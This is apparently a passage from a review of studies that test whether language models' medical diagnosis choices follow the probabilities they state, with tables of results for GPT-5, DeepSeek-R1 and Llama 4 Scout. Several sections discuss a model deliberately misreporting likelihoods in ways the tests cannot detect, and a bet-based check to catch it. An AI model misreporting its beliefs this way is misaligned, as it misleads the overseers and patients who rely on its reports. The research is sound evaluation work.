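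Responsiveness means that as the stated probability rises, the model's choices shift towards actions that are worth more if the patient is ill. Let d_a be the utility of action a if the patient is ill minus its utility if the patient is healthy. Responsiveness requires that, for some set of values of d_a that are not all equal, the average of d_a over the model's choices, Σ_a q_a·d_a, never falls as the stated probability rises.

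To see why, let q be the agent's choice probabilities at a belief of p, and q′ its choice probabilities at a higher belief of p′. At p, the agent does at least as well with q as with q′, and at p′ it does at least as well with q′ as with q. Adding these two inequalities cancels the penalties and leaves

(p′ − p)·Σ_a (q′_a − q_a)·d_a ≥ 0

Since p′ is higher than p, the average can't fall.

The two conditions are also enough. If a record is responsive, a theorem in convex analysis guarantees that a penalty exists under which an agent that believes the stated probabilities would choose each action exactly as often as the model did. If the record also satisfies sufficiency, those frequencies don't depend on who is ill, so the agent reproduces the whole record of stated probabilities, choices and illnesses. Any stricter test of that record would have to assume something about the utilities.

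Passing still doesn't prove that a model believes what it states, and Yamin and colleagues accept that a model could pass by deliberately misreporting. The conditions can't detect a distortion that keeps the stated probabilities distinct and in the same order. Suppose the booking assistant halves every chance of fog before reporting it. It switches to the train when the real chance passes 25%, which it reports as 12.5%, so an observer who trusts the report will conclude that the train has a utility of 0.875. Because the method allows any utilities, it would even pass a model that diagnosed an illness less often as the probability it stated for that illness rose.

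### Results on medical diagnosis

All 16 combinations of model and condition failed a statistical test of sufficiency. To measure how large the failures were, Yamin and colleagues trained an algorithm to predict each patient's illness from the stated probability, then trained it again with the model's choice as well. If the stated probability were sufficient, adding the choice wouldn't improve the predictions. The table shows the average improvement for each model, and the number of conditions for which its choices clearly satisfied responsiveness:

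| Language model | Reduction in squared prediction error | Clearly responsive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

The improvement was clearly above zero in only 8 of the 16 combinations, including all four for heart disease. For DeepSeek-R1 on infant colic, adding the choice made the predictions slightly worse. The statistical test may therefore exaggerate how widespread the failures are. It compares each answer with the three most similar ones, which may often be repeated answers about the same patient. The prediction method avoids this problem by testing only on patients not used in training.

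The models did better on responsiveness. In six of the seven combinations that weren't clearly responsive, the results were compatible with choices that never moved in the wrong direction. Llama 4 Scout's decisions about fever were the only clear violation.

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the stated probabilities were consistent with each other. A patient's chance of having a disease should equal the average of the chances within each subgroup, weighted by the patient's chance of belonging to it. The models usually broke this rule by much more than an algorithm trained on the real frequencies did, and those that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well here. A model's choices can therefore follow its stated likelihoods even when those likelihoods are inconsistent with the rules of probability, and expected utility requires likelihoods that follow those rules.

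### Inferring costs from choices

If we accept a model's stated probabilities as its beliefs, we can estimate what it values from its choices. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this with the same four models and the same four conditions. They gave each model three unknown costs: c_FP for a false alarm, c_FN for a missed illness and c_D for deferring. If the stated probability of illness is p, the expected costs are:

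- (1 − p)·c_FP for diagnosing the illness;
- p·c_FN for ruling it out; and
- c_D for deferring.

Suppose a false alarm carries a penalty of 1, a missed illness 4 and a deferral 0.5. The action with the lowest expected penalty is to rule the illness out when its probability p is below 12.5%, to diagnose it when p is above 50%, and to defer in between. The researchers assumed that models choose according to the Boltzmann model and looked for the penalties that made the observed decisions most probable. The Boltzmann model does not determine the overall scale of the penalties, so only their ratios are meaningful.

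They then counted how often each model took the action with the lowest expected cost. They did this with the fitted costs, with costs that the models stated themselves, and in a version where the prompt for the decision included the model's own stated probability. In that version, they fitted the costs again:

| Language model | Fitted costs | Costs the model stated | Fitted costs, with its probability in the prompt |
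|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% | 86.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 85.0% |

The first column shows a moderate fit, but a model can score high without using its stated probabilities. Some models deferred almost every time under the basic prompt, and a very small penalty for deferring fits that behaviour whatever probabilities they state.

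The models' stated costs fitted their decisions worse. They overstated how much worse a missed illness was than a false alarm, compared with the costs fitted to their decisions. Yamin and colleagues conclude that models can't reliably describe the goals behind their decisions. However, their prompt asked what the costs "should be" in a system for supporting clinical decisions, not which costs the model was using. It also described deferring as sending the patient for further testing, whereas in the decision task a model deferred by saying that it couldn't decide. These differences may explain some of the gap.

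Telling the models which costs to use usually moved the fitted costs towards those values, though often by too little or too much. The fitted costs moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of cases for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning.

The researchers also tried to predict how much each instruction would improve a model's decisions. Their predictions correlated with the actual improvements at 0.56 when they assumed the model would adopt the requested costs exactly, and at 0.91 when they used costs fitted to the new decisions. The second figure is partly circular, because the same decisions were used to fit the costs and to measure the improvement.

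### Measuring sensitivity to expected utility

A model can follow expected utility closely without acting on the likelihoods it states. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) proposes a measure of how closely an agent's choices track expected utility, whatever its beliefs and utilities are. The measure, which Helzner calls α, is the number β from the Boltzmann model. Setting the worst outcome's utility to 0 and the best to 1 fixes the scale of α. If two options then differ by 0.1 in expected utility, the agent picks the better one about 73% of the time when α is 10 and more than 99% of the time when α is 50.

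Helzner's main model estimates an agent's likelihoods, utilities and α from its choices, without using likelihoods the agent states. It assumes that the likelihoods depend in a fixed way on the features of each option. In simulations with realistic amounts of data, the method recovered α well but could hardly separate likelihoods from utilities. Adding choices between lotteries with known probabilities narrowed the range of uncertainty about the utilities by less than 1%, although such choices should in principle solve the problem because they reveal utilities directly. A high α therefore doesn't show which likelihoods a language model acts on.

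To illustrate the method, Helzner applied it to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model handled insurance claims and chose between bets on urns like Ellsberg's. The experiment varied the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. The results supported an effect of temperature on α in two of the four combinations of model and task and were inconclusive in the other two. Helzner doesn't use α to rank the two models by rationality, because its value depends on the design of the task. The urn results don't test for ambiguity aversion, because the method assumes that the choices are based on a single set of likelihoods.

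### What does a mismatch show?

When a model's choices don't fit its stated likelihoods, it may be misreporting the likelihoods it acts on, its preferences may be changing from one case to the next, or the prompt may be a poor way to find out what it believes. The studies include several checks that help distinguish these explanations.

A model could fail the sufficiency test because its stated probabilities vary randomly, even if it isn't misreporting them. When the researchers repeated the same question about the same patient, the stated probability typically varied by about 10 percentage points. If the model's decisions came from a steadier underlying estimate, they would contain information that any single stated number lacked. In the study of costs, Yamin and colleagues replaced each stated probability with the average of five answers, and the fitted cost ratios typically changed by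 less than 2%. Adding noise that changed the probabilities by about 10% of their value also made little difference. These checks support the cost estimates, but the researchers don't report repeating the sufficiency test with averaged answers.

Some models' stated likelihoods change a lot when the prompt is reworded. In the first study, Yamin and colleagues told the models that their probabilities would be scored by squared error, a rule that rewards honest answers. For three of the models, this changed the answers about as much as asking again. For Llama 4 Scout, it changed them by about 22 percentage points, more than twice as much as asking again did. Mentioning how bad errors would be shouldn't affect a likelihood, but in the study that did so, it moved Llama 4 Scout's answers by 22 points and DeepSeek-R1's by 16. The prompt may therefore explain much of Llama 4 Scout's poor results,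 but this explanation is less convincing for GPT-5 with high reasoning.

In the first study, the models still failed sufficiency after their stated probabilities were adjusted to match the real frequencies of illness. We learn little from this, because sufficiency doesn't depend on whether the probabilities are accurate. A model that always outputs 20% when the real figure is 40% would get the same result if it output 40% instead.

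None of these checks would catch a model that consistently reports half the likelihood it acts on. To detect that, researchers could ask whether the model would rather win a prize if a patient turns out to be ill or win the same prize with a stated probability, such as 30%. A model that reports a 15% chance of illness but prefers to bet on the illness is acting on a higher likelihood than it reports.

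The best evidence about unstable preferences comes from putting a model's own stated probability in its prompt. An agent already acting on that number would learn nothing from it and would choose as before. But the models deferred less, as if the penalty for deferring had grown. Their earlier decisions may not have been based on the number they stated, or their preferences may have changed with the wording. They may also have treated the number as new evidence from someone else, because the prompt said only that it "has been estimated".

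Supplying the real probabilities had a similar effect. When the researchers predicted the benefit by holding each model's costs fixed, the predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements, but refitting the costs as well raised the correlation to 0.75. GPT-5 with high reasoning always took the action with the lowest fitted cost when the prompt included its own probability, so an inability to use a probability doesn't explain its weaker fit under the basic prompt.
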